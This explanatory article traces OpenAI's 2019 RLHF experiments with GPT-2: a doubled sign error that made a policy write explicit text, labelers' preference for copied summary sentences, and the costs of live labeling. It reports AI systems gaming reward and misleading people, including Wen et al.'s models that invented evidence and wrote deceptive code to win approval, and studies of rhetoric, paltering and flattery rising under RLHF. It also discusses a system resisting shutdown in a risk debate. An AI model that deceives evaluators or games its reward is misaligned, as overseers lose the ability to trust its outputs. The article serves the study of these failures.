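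A more basic problem with the win rates is that the people who judged the models came from the same pool of labelers that had trained them. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous". A high win rate shows that the reward model and the policy have fitted these labelers' choices, but not that the choices capture what the researchers wanted. Training also rewards the policy for exploiting any quirks in how the labelers work. The risk seems fairly small for the style tasks, since readers can easily see whether a 24-token continuation is cheerful.

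### The sign error

In one run, a bug introduced while reorganizing the code reversed the sign of the reward. According to the paper, a reversed reward usually produces incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The model "optimized for negative sentiment while still regularizing towards natural language", and it soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

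It may seem odd that a second reversed sign kept the text fluent. The intended objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho)$$

Suppose that a bug puts a minus sign in front of the whole expression. Training then maximizes

$$-\mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho)$$

The policy now earns reward for moving away from the reference model. If it always writes the same output $y$, its divergence is $-\log \rho(y \mid x)$, so the objective equals

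$$-r(x, y) - \beta \log \rho(y \mid x)$$

The second term grows as the text becomes less probable. At β = 0.1, always writing the 24-token nonsense phrase from the earlier example, with its divergence of about 166 nats, adds 16.6 points to the reward. The reward model's scores for ordinary continuations have a standard deviation of 1, so no sentence, however gloomy, can earn as much, and the policy ends up writing gibberish. The controller would worsen the problem, because it raises β when the policy has drifted too far, and here a higher β increases the reward for drifting.

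Now suppose that only the reward changes sign and the penalty still works as a penalty. Training maximizes

$$-\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho)$$

This is the original problem with $-r$ in place of $r$, so the formula for the best policy still applies:

$$\pi_{\text{rev}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{-r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z'(x)}$$

where $Z'$ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. An output needs two things to become common under this policy: a low score, and a reasonable probability under the reference model. Nonsense fails the second condition.

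In the earlier example with three outputs, the reference probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the rewards were 0, 1 and 2. With the reward reversed and β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 0.37 and 0.14. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.5, 0.11 and 0.03, which add up to 0.64. Dividing by that total gives the new probabilities, 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. The average reward falls from 0.70 under the reference model to 0.26, with a divergence of only 0.19 nats. The small divergence keeps the output fluent, and no other policy that stays this close to the reference model has a lower average reward.

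The table compares the three objectives at β = 1, with the nonsense phrase added as a fourth possible output:

| What training maximizes | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Nonsense phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus penalty (intended) | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | almost 0 |
| Reversed reward minus penalty | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | almost 0 |
| Reversed reward plus penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI's description of the output matches the second row. Reversing each term once would give the third row, so the penalty's sign must have changed twice, once on its own and once along with everything else:

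$$r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho} \;\;\to\;\; r + \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho} \;\;\to\;\; -r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of a 2024 explainer video, gives the same interpretation. It suggests that somebody may have deleted a minus sign in front of a quantity that the code used in both places, but this is a guess because OpenAI never published the faulty code. The team's whole account of the incident is one paragraph, with no samples or training curves.

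### Why the text became explicit

The labeling instructions determined what kind of text the reversed run produced. For the sentiment task, labelers had to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and never choose it, even if it was cheerful. The reward model therefore learned to score explicit continuations below both happy and sad ones. Once the sign of the reward was reversed, explicit text scored highest, so the policy was trained to produce material that the rule was meant to exclude. Without that rule, the reversed run would presumably have produced sad or violent text instead.

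The reference model probably made this easier. Some of the BookCorpus excerpts printed in the paper are romantic scenes, so text that leads toward sex was not especially unlikely for a model tuned on those books. The penalty would have discouraged the policy from producing it only slightly.

The video script also describes a feedback loop. As the policy's continuations became more explicit, labelers kept rejecting the worst of them. This taught the reward model to recognize such text more precisely, and the reversed reward then pushed the policy further toward producing it. OpenAI did not describe the run in this much detail, but live labeling would produce such a loop.

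A policy can also collapse onto one subject when the reward has the correct sign. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behavior, retells the story of another OpenAI policy, which a team under Paul Christiano accidentally trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. It steered every story to a wedding party. The transitions were usually reasonable, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. Christiano explained that a weak predictor of sentiment is more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding scores highest however the story begins. The same reasoning applies to the reversed run, where explicit text was probably what the reward model could most confidently rate lowest.

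### Why nobody stopped the run

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after training had finished. The paper suggests that labelers could have stopped the run, so they were evidently reading the output in the meantime, but the system gave them no way to raise an alarm. Scale's software sent them an excerpt with four continuations and returned their choice as a number from 0 to 3. A labeler who saw four explicit continuations could only pick the least bad one, and the data recorded that choice the same way as a choice among four pleasant ones. Since the reward model learned only from differences between options, the labelers' choices could not show that every option had become unacceptable.

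In live runs, some questions mixed two continuations from the current policy with two from the original model, to track how often the current policy won. In the run with the reversed reward, labelers who followed the instructions would have chosen the original model's text almost every time. If that run collected such comparisons, a program that halted training when the win rate collapsed would have caught the error.

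Ziegler and colleagues instead proposed a human safeguard like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. They wrote that it could have prevented the outcome "by allowing any labeler to stop a problematic training process". The labelers were the only people who could have known that night that something was wrong, but the paper gave no design for the mechanism. Labelers would need to know which bad outputs are normal during training, since an untrained policy also produces some offensive text. There would also have to be a rule for how many complaints should stop a run, because false alarms would interrupt training needlessly.

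By 2026, people were discussing the power to stop or slow training at the level of whole companies. Fortune (2026) reported on recent training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI, and on an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In it, more than 1,100 employees of four leading AI developers asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. These measures put the decision in the hands of executives and officials, whereas the 2019 proposal would have given it to contract workers.

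### How safety researchers have used the incident

Two surveys of AI risk present the run as an example of well-intentioned people causing harm by accident. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) places it in a chapter on organizational failures that opens with the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares it to the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which it blames on a missing hyphen. The comparison with engineering accidents is fair, but both surveys add details that OpenAI did not report. The first describes the output as "hate-filled" as well as sexually explicit, and the second states as fact that the team changed a plus to a minus.

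More speculatively, the same mistake in a far more capable system might produce the worst outcome imaginable. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* calls outcomes worse than everyone's quick death "hyperexistential". To avoid them, it recommends not giving an early system an exact representation $V$ of everything people value, because a small change could then make the system optimize $-V$. The 2019 reward model had a crude version of this problem, because in learning what labelers liked best, it also learned what they liked least.

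The forum thread *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* starts from OpenAI's incident. One participant argued that developers would switch off a system that began to behave this way, and that it would not learn quickly enough to stop them. This participant estimated a less than one-in-a-million chance that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed. Another lowered an initial estimate of about 1 in 3,000 by a factor of ten in response to the argument, but still worried that developers might be negligent or that an AI might learn faster than expected. A third pointed out that a reversed goal is dangerous only if almost everything else about the system is right, including its description of what people value.

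The disagreement depends largely on whether bad behavior would become visible while the system is still too weak to resist correction. The incident offers less reassurance on this point than the first participant suggested. According to the thread, OpenAI switched its system off, but by OpenAI's own account the run finished before anyone noticed the problem. It was harmless because a model writing 24 tokens of fiction can do little damage. GPT-2 also already had knowledge when the run began. It could write fluently before the reward was reversed, and that fluency made the result very different from an ordinary bug. The output was so obviously wrong that a single look was enough to spot the problem, but the run provides no evidence about a system that could hide such a change.

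### Other reversals

Sign errors are common in reinforcement learning. The participant who gave the one-in-a-million estimate had made the same mistake many times, and expected that it would usually produce a system that fails to learn at all. The OpenAI run was unusual because the penalty remained intact, so the model learned the opposite goal competently. Neither survey lists another accidental case of this kind.

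In the best-known parallel, a company that designs drugs with machine learning deliberately set its system to seek out toxicity instead of avoiding it, to find out how easily the software could be misused. Within six hours, the software had proposed one of the most potent known chemical warfare agents and many candidates that it predicted would be deadlier. As in the OpenAI run, the model of harm that the system needed to avoid harmful outputs was also enough to find them.

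Other documented errors in training code have been less dramatic and harder to notice. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examines a study that concluded that training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. In the setting it analyzes, the reward had the correct sign, but the code cut reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions lacked the information needed to answer them. With that and other bugs fixed, the finding changed direction, and training appeared to make the models' answers much more accurate.

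Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* covers errors that lasted much longer. A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers try to keep it hidden from the reward function so that training does not teach the model to disguise its reasoning. Anthropic reported that a technical error affecting Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had exposed about 8% of these chains to the reward function. OpenAI's team found its reversed reward as soon as it looked at the finished model, but Anthropic's error left nothing as obvious in the output and went unnoticed for a long time.

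## The 2019 summarizers that learned to copy

Judging a summary takes longer than judging the mood of a short continuation, because the labeler must read the source, decide what matters in it and check the summary against it. When Ziegler and colleagues moved from the style tasks to summarization, labelers strongly preferred the trained policies' summaries to human-written ones. But those policies mostly copied sentences from the source, and the researchers thought the human summaries were better.

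### The task and the competing summaries

The team used two datasets. The TL;DR dataset pairs Reddit posts with short summaries by the people who posted them. CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with the highlights that the news sites published alongside them. GPT-2 received up to 500 tokens of a post or article, followed by "TL;DR:", and wrote up to 75 tokens. During training, the team gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without a line break between the 55th and 75th tokens, which pushed the model toward summaries of about that length.

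The team used live labeling to gather 60,000 four-way comparisons per dataset for the main policies, 12 times as many as the style tasks had needed. Without mentioning copying, the team told labelers that a good summary is useful, accurately states the important points and makes sense on its own. A bad summary included information missing from the source or, for news articles, a quotation that did not appear there word for word.

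This time the team kept β fixed, at 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news. Both values allow a large change in behavior. The reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's outputs. Under the formula for the best policy, if one summary scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. That factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 300 trillion at β = 0.03. Even with training well short of this optimum, a rare kind of summary could become dominant if the reward model consistently scored it higher.

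The main policy had five competitors:

- the untuned GPT-2, which received only the "TL;DR:" prompt
- a supervised model, fine-tuned on the full set of human-written reference summaries
- the supervised model after further training on 60,000 human labels
- lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the source
- the reference summaries themselves, which the main policy never saw in training

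### The labelers' verdicts and the ROUGE scores

As in the style tasks, the majority of three labelers decided each of 1,024 items per pairing, following the same instructions as in training.

| Pairing (win rate of the first) | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Main policy against untuned model | 96% | 91% |
| Main policy against supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Main policy against supervised model with 60,000 labels | 80% | 74% |
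| Main policy against reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Main policy against lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| Lead-3 against supervised model | 97% | 89% |
| Lead-3 against supervised model with 60,000 labels | 75% | 85% |
| Lead-3 against reference summaries | 97% | 89% |

The policy trained on 60,000 human judgments beat the human-written reference summaries but lost to a rule that a programmer could write in one line. Ziegler and colleagues called the wins over the reference summaries "worrisome".

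On both datasets, the supervised model scored higher on ROUGE than the main policy, although labelers had preferred the main policy by a wide margin. The supervised model with 60,000 labels had the highest ROUGE scores, narrowly ahead of lead-3 on news. ROUGE measures overlap with the reference summaries, so using it to judge quality assumes that those summaries are good, and the labelers had rejected nearly all of them. ROUGE scores and the labelers' preferences therefore could not both be tracking quality.

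The results also leave it unclear how many labels the task needs. On Reddit, the policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the 15,000-label policy on 79% of posts but lost to the 30,000-label policy on 60%. On news, the 60,000-label policy beat the 30,000-label one but narrowly lost to the 15,000-label one, which also had a higher ROUGE score. Each comparison used 1,024 items, too many for sampling error to explain most of these reversals. Differences between training runs could probably explain them, but the team could not afford to repeat runs with human labels. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support OpenAI's announcement that summarization "required 60k human labels".

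### How much the policies copied

The next table combines three measures. The copying rates come from OpenAI's post, which lists the share of summary sentences that do not appear in the source. For the accuracy figures, the researchers read 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and counted those that made only statements the source supports. The ROUGE figure is the average of three versions of the score.

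| Summaries | Sentences copied whole (Reddit / news) | Accurate, out of 30 (Reddit / news) | ROUGE (Reddit / news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 1% / 3% | not tested | not applicable |
| Lead-3 | all, by design | not tested | 11.8 / 31.6 |
| Untuned model | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 10.6 / 20.6 |
| Supervised model | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 11.9 / 31.1 |
| Main policy | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | 11.2 / 28.7 |
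| Supervised model with 60,000 labels | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 12.5 / 31.6 |

Several summarization systems of the time had a component for copying words from the source. GPT-2 had none, so the copying came entirely from training on the labelers' choices.

In one Reddit post, a musician describes being deeply moved by a singer's work without knowing why, and envying her ability. The main policy copied the start of the second paragraph, dropping a single word, and stopped before the parts about puzzlement and envy. The supervised model with human labels paraphrased the post, but wrote that the musician wanted to listen to the songs "all the time". The post instead says that the musician can take only a few songs.

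The main policy did not always copy from the top. In that post, it skipped an opening remark about where the writer had first meant to publish it. The team tested this on 3,762 posts that began with a word such as "hi", "okay" or "so". The policy's summaries started with the source's first three words for 28.3% of all posts but for only 0.2% of these. On news, the team looked at articles with a colon among the first three words, such as "Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown". The rate was 77.6% for all articles and 1.4% for these.

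This is why Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers", but the human labels may not be the reason the models skipped such openings. The untuned model also avoided them, with the rate falling from 1.3% to zero on Reddit posts and from 10.4% to 1.0% on news. GPT-2 may have learned to skip greetings in pretraining, and the labels may have taught it only to copy. The team acknowledged that it could not show the reward model had learned anything beyond a preference for copied text.

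Starting from the supervised model greatly reduced the copying, for reasons that remain unclear. For news articles, a lower starting rate cannot explain the reduction, because the supervised model already copied about twice as many sentences as the untuned one.

### What copying did for accuracy

In a sample of only 30, 26 accurate summaries are compatible with a true rate of about 70% to 95%, and 8 with a rate of about 14% to 44%. These ranges do not overlap, and neither do the ones for news, so the main policy was clearly more accurate than the supervised model. The researchers could usually recognize a copied summary on sight, so the check was not blind. It also measured only whether the statements were true, not whether they were the important ones.

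The supervised models' paraphrases often swapped names or merged several sentences into a false one. Human labels raised the number of accurate summaries only from 8 to 11 on Reddit posts and from 19 to 20 on news, changes too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy improved greatly only where the policy had stopped paraphrasing.

### Two explanations for the copying

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The untuned model sometimes copied sentences. Copied sentences are usually true, but most of the sentences it wrote itself were not. Labelers who followed the instructions would have chosen the copied summaries, and training would have made copying more common.

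The second explanation is that hurried labelers used copying as a shortcut. Finding a sentence in the source is much faster than checking a paraphrase. OpenAI's post describes the rule as "if the summary copies, then select it". The news instructions may have encouraged this by telling labelers to reject quotations that were not word for word.

Both explanations predict that copied summaries will beat GPT-2's paraphrases, since most of those were wrong. They differ on accurate paraphrases. If labelers were checking facts, an accurate human summary should do much better against lead-3 than an inaccurate machine summary does, but if they were checking for copying, the human summary should do just as badly.

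Lead-3 beat the reference summaries on 97% of posts and 89% of articles, the same rates at which it beat the supervised model. But the researchers considered the reference summaries accurate, while they had found errors in 22 of the supervised model's 30 Reddit summaries. On these figures, accuracy did not help a paraphrase at all, which supports the shortcut explanation. The explanation also fits the fairly close results between lead-3 and the main policy, since both copy.

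Labelers must have been responding to more than whole copied sentences, perhaps also to length or to shorter copied phrases. Against lead-3 on Reddit posts, the supervised model with human labels won 25% of the time and the reference summaries won 3%, though neither copied many whole sentences. Most of the model's summaries also contained errors.

A third possibility is that the reference summaries were poor. The musician's own summary of the post about the singer reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A labeler could reasonably prefer three copied sentences to that.

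For news, this possibility has good support. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) reports that annotators rated the reference summaries in CNN/Daily Mail and a second news dataset below the output of most automatic systems. Its researchers had to hire freelance writers to get human summaries worth comparing with a model's. In 2020, closely supervised labelers still preferred lead-3 to the CNN/Daily Mail references, and Stiennon and colleagues found those judgments reasonable when they checked a sample. The 89% on news is therefore weak evidence for a shortcut.

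The 97% on Reddit posts is better evidence. Simple copying baselines did poorly on Reddit posts with the 2020 labelers, although by then the team had also removed posts with very short or very long reference summaries. All three causes probably contributed, with the shortcut mattering most on Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues inferred the shortcut from the results and published no data on how labelers worked. Having labelers compare lead-3 with three sentences copied at random would have tested it directly, since a labeler who checks only for copying would have no reason to prefer either.

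### How often labelers and researchers agreed

Five different labelers answered 5% of all the questions. For a sample of 100 such questions, two of the researchers also chose the best of the four outputs. An appendix to the paper gives these rates of agreement:

| Pair | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
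| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

The paper's main text gives 38% for sentiment and 46% for Reddit summaries as the rates of agreement between researchers and labelers, but its appendix gives those numbers as the agreement between pairs of labelers. The margins of error suggest that the appendix is right. The average for researchers and labelers should be noisier because it depends on the choices of just two researchers, and the 38% and 46% figures have the smaller margins.

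The difference matters for the shortcut. Suppose that labelers share the researchers' standard but apply it only a fraction $s$ of the time and otherwise choose at random. If two researchers agree with probability $A$, then

$$P(\text{two labelers agree}) = 0.25 + s^2 (A - 0.25)$$

$$P(\text{researcher and labeler agree}) = 0.25 + s\,(A - 0.25)$$

For sentiment, the first equation gives $s \approx 0.59$, and the second then predicts that researchers and labelers agree 47% of the time. The measured rate was 44%, well within the margin. For Reddit summaries, $s$ is about 0.76 and the predicted rate is 52%, but the measured rate was 38%. Careless labeling can therefore explain the sentiment figures but not the summary figures. On summaries, labelers agreed with one another more than with the researchers, so they seem to have shared a standard different from the researchers'.

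This conclusion has two weaknesses. If the main text is right and the appendix has its rows swapped, the anomaly is in the sentiment task instead. Also, the sample included only summaries from the untuned model, which rarely copied, so the labelers' shared standard may have involved more than copying.

A shortcut that labelers share is hard to catch with the usual quality checks. Scale screened its freelancers with benchmark questions whose answers several trusted labelers had agreed on. If the trusted labelers were using the shortcut too, the screening would have favored freelancers who did the same. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they failed to detect the behavior, and partly blamed the difficulty of controlling quality during live labeling.

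Even the two researchers disagreed on almost 40% of the questions. The four summaries often had different faults, and people differ on how bad a missing point is compared with a false detail. The team suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of choosing the best one. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both are real, which would make honest work easier to recognize.

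### Later evidence on how raters work

Among studies from 2025 and 2026 of how people rate text, *Real-World Summarization* (2025) offers the closest parallel to the 2019 shortcut. In that study, 124 crowd workers looked for unsupported statements in short highlights of longer descriptions. Only 24% of them passed both attention checks, despite a bonus for doing so. In-house experts reviewed a sample of the passages that workers had marked as errors and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspected that workers had marked information as false when they could not quickly find it in the source. A labeler with that habit would favor copied sentences, because they are the easiest to find.

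De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how people read before choosing. They blurred the text so that the 300 participants had to move a mouse over the words to see them. They collected three judgments on each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses. Participants often decided before reaching the end of a response, and they skipped more of the response they rejected than of the one they chose. Their choices matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

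Participants who agreed with each other had read 58% of the words, and those who disagreed had read 57%. De Langis and colleagues took this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of the labels. But the 2019 results suggest that agreement may not show that labels are good, because people who take the same shortcut will also agree.

Some ratings may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses, received scores across the entire scale. It recommends giving raters the same item twice to find the questions on which they have no stable opinion. This would expose random answers but not shortcuts, because a labeler can apply a shortcut consistently.

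### Approval without better answers

The 2019 models' copying did limited harm because copied sentences are usually true. A model that learned to write convincing falsehoods would be worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training can teach a model to do this. An ICLR Blogposts article later identified bugs in the study's code.

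In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. One version of the model was trained with a reward model built from judgments of such arguments, and another with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. In a pilot study, students had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the training reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests available.

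| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the share of correct outputs. The reading model invented more plausible evidence, and the programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read and still passed the students' tests. The evaluators had not become lazier, since the readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

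The bugs change what the reading results mean. Besides the shortened passages, ICLR Blogposts points out that the reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% with a newer model, complete passages for both the policy and the reward model, and a few smaller changes. Wen's team replied that they had limited the reward model's information intentionally, because real evaluators often cannot check a long source either.

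The critics tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these models still stands. It shows what happens when training includes no way to check an answer against its source, but not how often this happens when the reward model has access to the evidence. In 2019 the reward model received the post or article along with the summary, but it learned from people who may not have compared the two.

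Other studies have found that approval can rise without an improvement in honesty. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%. On a test called Marketplace, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained a model on feedback from a simulated audience. Real people preferred the trained model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This suggests that what a model learns from simulated judges can carry over to real ones, although a more appealing description is not necessarily misleading.

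A product's users can have exploitable habits too. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in public use, describes an attempt to predict which responses would get a thumbs-up. In a small study, the predictions mostly agreed with a reward model trained on preferences. But users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and often gave one at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot thanked them or said good night. Training directly on the predictions would therefore have encouraged long answers and flattery. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using the predictions as a reward for reinforcement learning and kept them only as an extra score for ranking sampled responses.

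## Labeling during training, and why it was given up

The labelers' shortcut went undetected partly because the summarization labels arrived while the policy was training, and the reward model often learned from them before anyone could check their quality. Ziegler and colleagues had expected this live labeling to be crucial. It seemed to improve the summaries, but it caused so much trouble that they planned to stop using it.

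### Why the labels had to keep coming

A reward model trained only on the starting model's outputs may misjudge a policy whose outputs have become very different, as Christiano and colleagues had found in Pong. In summarization the policy changed a lot, from rarely copying sentences to copying most of them. Labelers who saw only the untuned model's summaries would rarely have compared two copied summaries, yet the reward model would later have to tell good copied summaries from bad ones.

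### How the live system ran

For summarization, the system worked as follows:

1. The untuned GPT-2 wrote four summaries of each post, and labelers at Scale AI chose the best one. The first reward model trained on these choices.
2. PPO began training the policy against that reward model. Meanwhile, the program sampled new summaries from the current policy and sent them to Scale. According to OpenAI's post, answers typically came back in about 30 minutes.
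3. Before each training episode (one summary of one post), the program compared the number of labels received with a schedule. If the labels had fallen behind, training paused until they caught up.
4. At 19 points during the run, the program trained a new reward model on every label received so far. Each one started again from the original GPT-2 with a random final layer and went through the labels once. The policy continued from where it was.

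The 2017 system had no such schedule. Its policy kept training no matter how fast people labeled, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that uneven labeling had concentrated the labels on a few kinds of situation. One simulated robot progressed irregularly because a contractor departed from the usual labeling schedule. Pausing training prevented uneven labeling by tying the number of labels to the policy's progress.

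The schedule set the number of labels due before episode $n$:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of labels collected before policy training, $N$ is the total for the run and $N_\pi$ is the number of episodes, which was 2 million. Ziegler and colleagues did not give $N_0$ for their runs. Suppose it was 10,000 and the total was 60,000. At the halfway point, $n/N_\pi$ is 0.5, so the large bracket equals 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. Three quarters of the remaining 50,000 labels, or 37,500, are due by then. Adding the initial 10,000 gives 47,500.

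| Share of training completed | Labels due |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 |
| 25% | 31,875 |
| 50% | 47,500 |
| 75% | 56,875 |
| 100% | 60,000 |

The schedule puts most of the labeling early in training, presumably because an early label can guide more of the training. But few labels then cover the policy's final outputs, which differ most from the starting model's. In this example, only 3,125 labels are scheduled for the last quarter of training.

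The retrainings followed the same pattern because the team spaced them evenly by labels rather than episodes. If they were 2,500 labels apart, the first came after about 51,000 episodes and the last after about 1.55 million. In that case, the policy trained against a fixed reward model for its final 450,000 episodes. Collecting all the labels in advance is the extreme case of the same formula, with $N_0 = N$.

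To keep the labelers busy, the program requested labels up to 1,000 ahead of schedule, so even labels collected during training were for samples from a slightly older policy. At the start of the example, the schedule calls for one label every 20 episodes, so 1,000 labels correspond to 20,000 episodes, or 1% of the run.

The total of 60,000 also overstates the variety of the data. The team gave 5% of the questions to five labelers each, so the labels cover only about 50,000 different questions. The team used some of those questions to track the policy's progress and could reuse them to train the reward model.

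### What live labeling achieved

On the style tasks, live and advance labeling had tied. For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues compared two policies that each used 60,000 labels:

| Measure | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Live policy's win rate against the advance policy | 64% | 65% |
| ROUGE, live labels | 11.2 | 28.7 |
| ROUGE, advance labels | 11.1 | 25.6 |

The paper's introduction gives the win rate on Reddit posts as 71%, without explaining why this differs from the 64% in the full table of results. The 64% is probably the better figure.

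Each win rate is based on 1,024 items, so the choice of posts and articles cannot explain such large leads. Differences between training runs might explain them. The policy trained with 30,000 labels had beaten the one trained with 60,000 on 60% of Reddit posts, and 64% from one pair of runs is not much higher. Live labeling won on both datasets, which strengthens the case for it.

The ROUGE scores add little to the comparison. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that the 3-point gap on news could be mostly noise, and there was almost no gap on Reddit. A live policy with only 15,000 labels scored 29.6 on news, four points above the advance policy with 60,000, but it scored lower than the advance policy on Reddit posts.

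The judges came from the same pool of labelers who had favored copied sentences, so the live policy may have won some comparisons only because it had learned their habits more thoroughly. However, when the researchers read the summaries themselves, they noticed that those from the advance policy were often inaccurate. OpenAI's post went further, saying that advance labeling "performed poorly", although the advance policy still won more than a third of the comparisons.

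The team assumed from the beginning that it would need live labeling, so it gathered the advance labels under the same fast turnaround as the live ones. This makes the comparison cleaner, since the main difference was which model's outputs the labelers saw. But it also means the team didn't use the main practical benefit of advance labeling, which is time to check the labels before training. Carefully checked advance labels might have narrowed the gap.

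### What it cost

Live labeling combined label collection, reward model training and policy training, which could otherwise run separately, into one system. That system ran across many machines and took longer to write, and a bug in any part would break the whole run. The team's released code included only the version that used labels collected in advance.

Debugging was slow because the researchers could not easily change one part without changing the others. They often had to switch temporarily to advance labeling, for example to train a reward model by itself, and switch back once they had fixed the problem.

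The most serious problem was label quality. Scale mixed its test questions into each freelancer's work to keep a running estimate of how reliable that person was. But the estimate took time to build, and meanwhile the person's other answers were going back to OpenAI. By the time Scale identified a bad worker, the reward model might already have been trained on that worker's choices, and the policy might have been trained on the reward model's scores. Deleting the labels before the next retraining could repair the reward model, but it would not undo the changes to the policy. Drops in quality often became apparent only after a run had finished, sometimes long after.

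The test questions also became less useful as training went on. They showed outputs from the original model, so at first nobody could tell them apart from the real questions. As the policy changed, freelancers could have told the two apart and been careful only on the tests. Even an honest freelancer's test results would have measured skill at judging the original model's text rather than the current policy's.

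The team had dropped ratings from 1 to 10, partly because they drifted as the policy changed. Such ratings would have made matters worse, because each new reward model was trained on all the labels so far and would have treated a 7 from late in training as equal to a 7 from the beginning.

Finding good workers also produced answers that the experiments never used, including those to test questions and all those from workers whom Scale removed. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that in a short run these unused answers could easily outnumber the labels the run needed.

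The researchers concluded that data quality was probably what limited their results, and that live labeling had lowered that quality. They based this on experience rather than measurement, since all of their labels came from the fast process and they had no slower, better-checked set for comparison.

### The batched alternative

Ziegler and colleagues proposed a compromise in which labelers would first judge a large batch of the starting model's outputs. The researchers would train a reward model on those labels, freeze it and train the policy against it. They would then collect labels on a batch of the new policy's outputs and repeat the process, retraining the reward model from scratch on all the labels so far.

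Labeling a batch can take days instead of half an hour, which leaves time to find workers who label badly before the reward model trains on their labels. Researchers can also rerun or repair one stage without changing the others. But the reward model falls further out of date within each round, because the policy finishes training before anyone labels its new outputs.

Batches also make it easier to choose which examples to label. The labels train only the reward model, and that training is ordinary supervised learning, so the team could use existing methods for picking the most informative examples from a large unlabeled pool.

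Ziegler and colleagues cited work at Facebook as a precedent. In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), Li, Miller and colleagues trained small chatbots to answer questions about short stories and films. A simulated teacher told the bot whether each answer was right. Varying how many answers the bot gave before it learned from the feedback made little difference to the results.

Li and colleagues then made each batch as large as the whole dataset and trained the bot fully on one batch before collecting the next. On one task, the teacher rewarded only half of the correct answers, and the bot learned to imitate the answers that had earned a reward. Its accuracy over six rounds was 74%, 87%, 90%, 96%, 96% and 98%.

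A second method, in which the bot learned by predicting the teacher's written replies, was much less stable. The bot's accuracy over the six rounds was 99%, 96%, 100%, 30%, 100% and 29%. Once the bot was nearly always right, a new batch contained too few negative replies to learn from, and the bot began to predict the same thing every time. Giving each type of reply equal weight fixed this. Retraining on all earlier labels, as Ziegler and colleagues proposed, should also reduce the risk.

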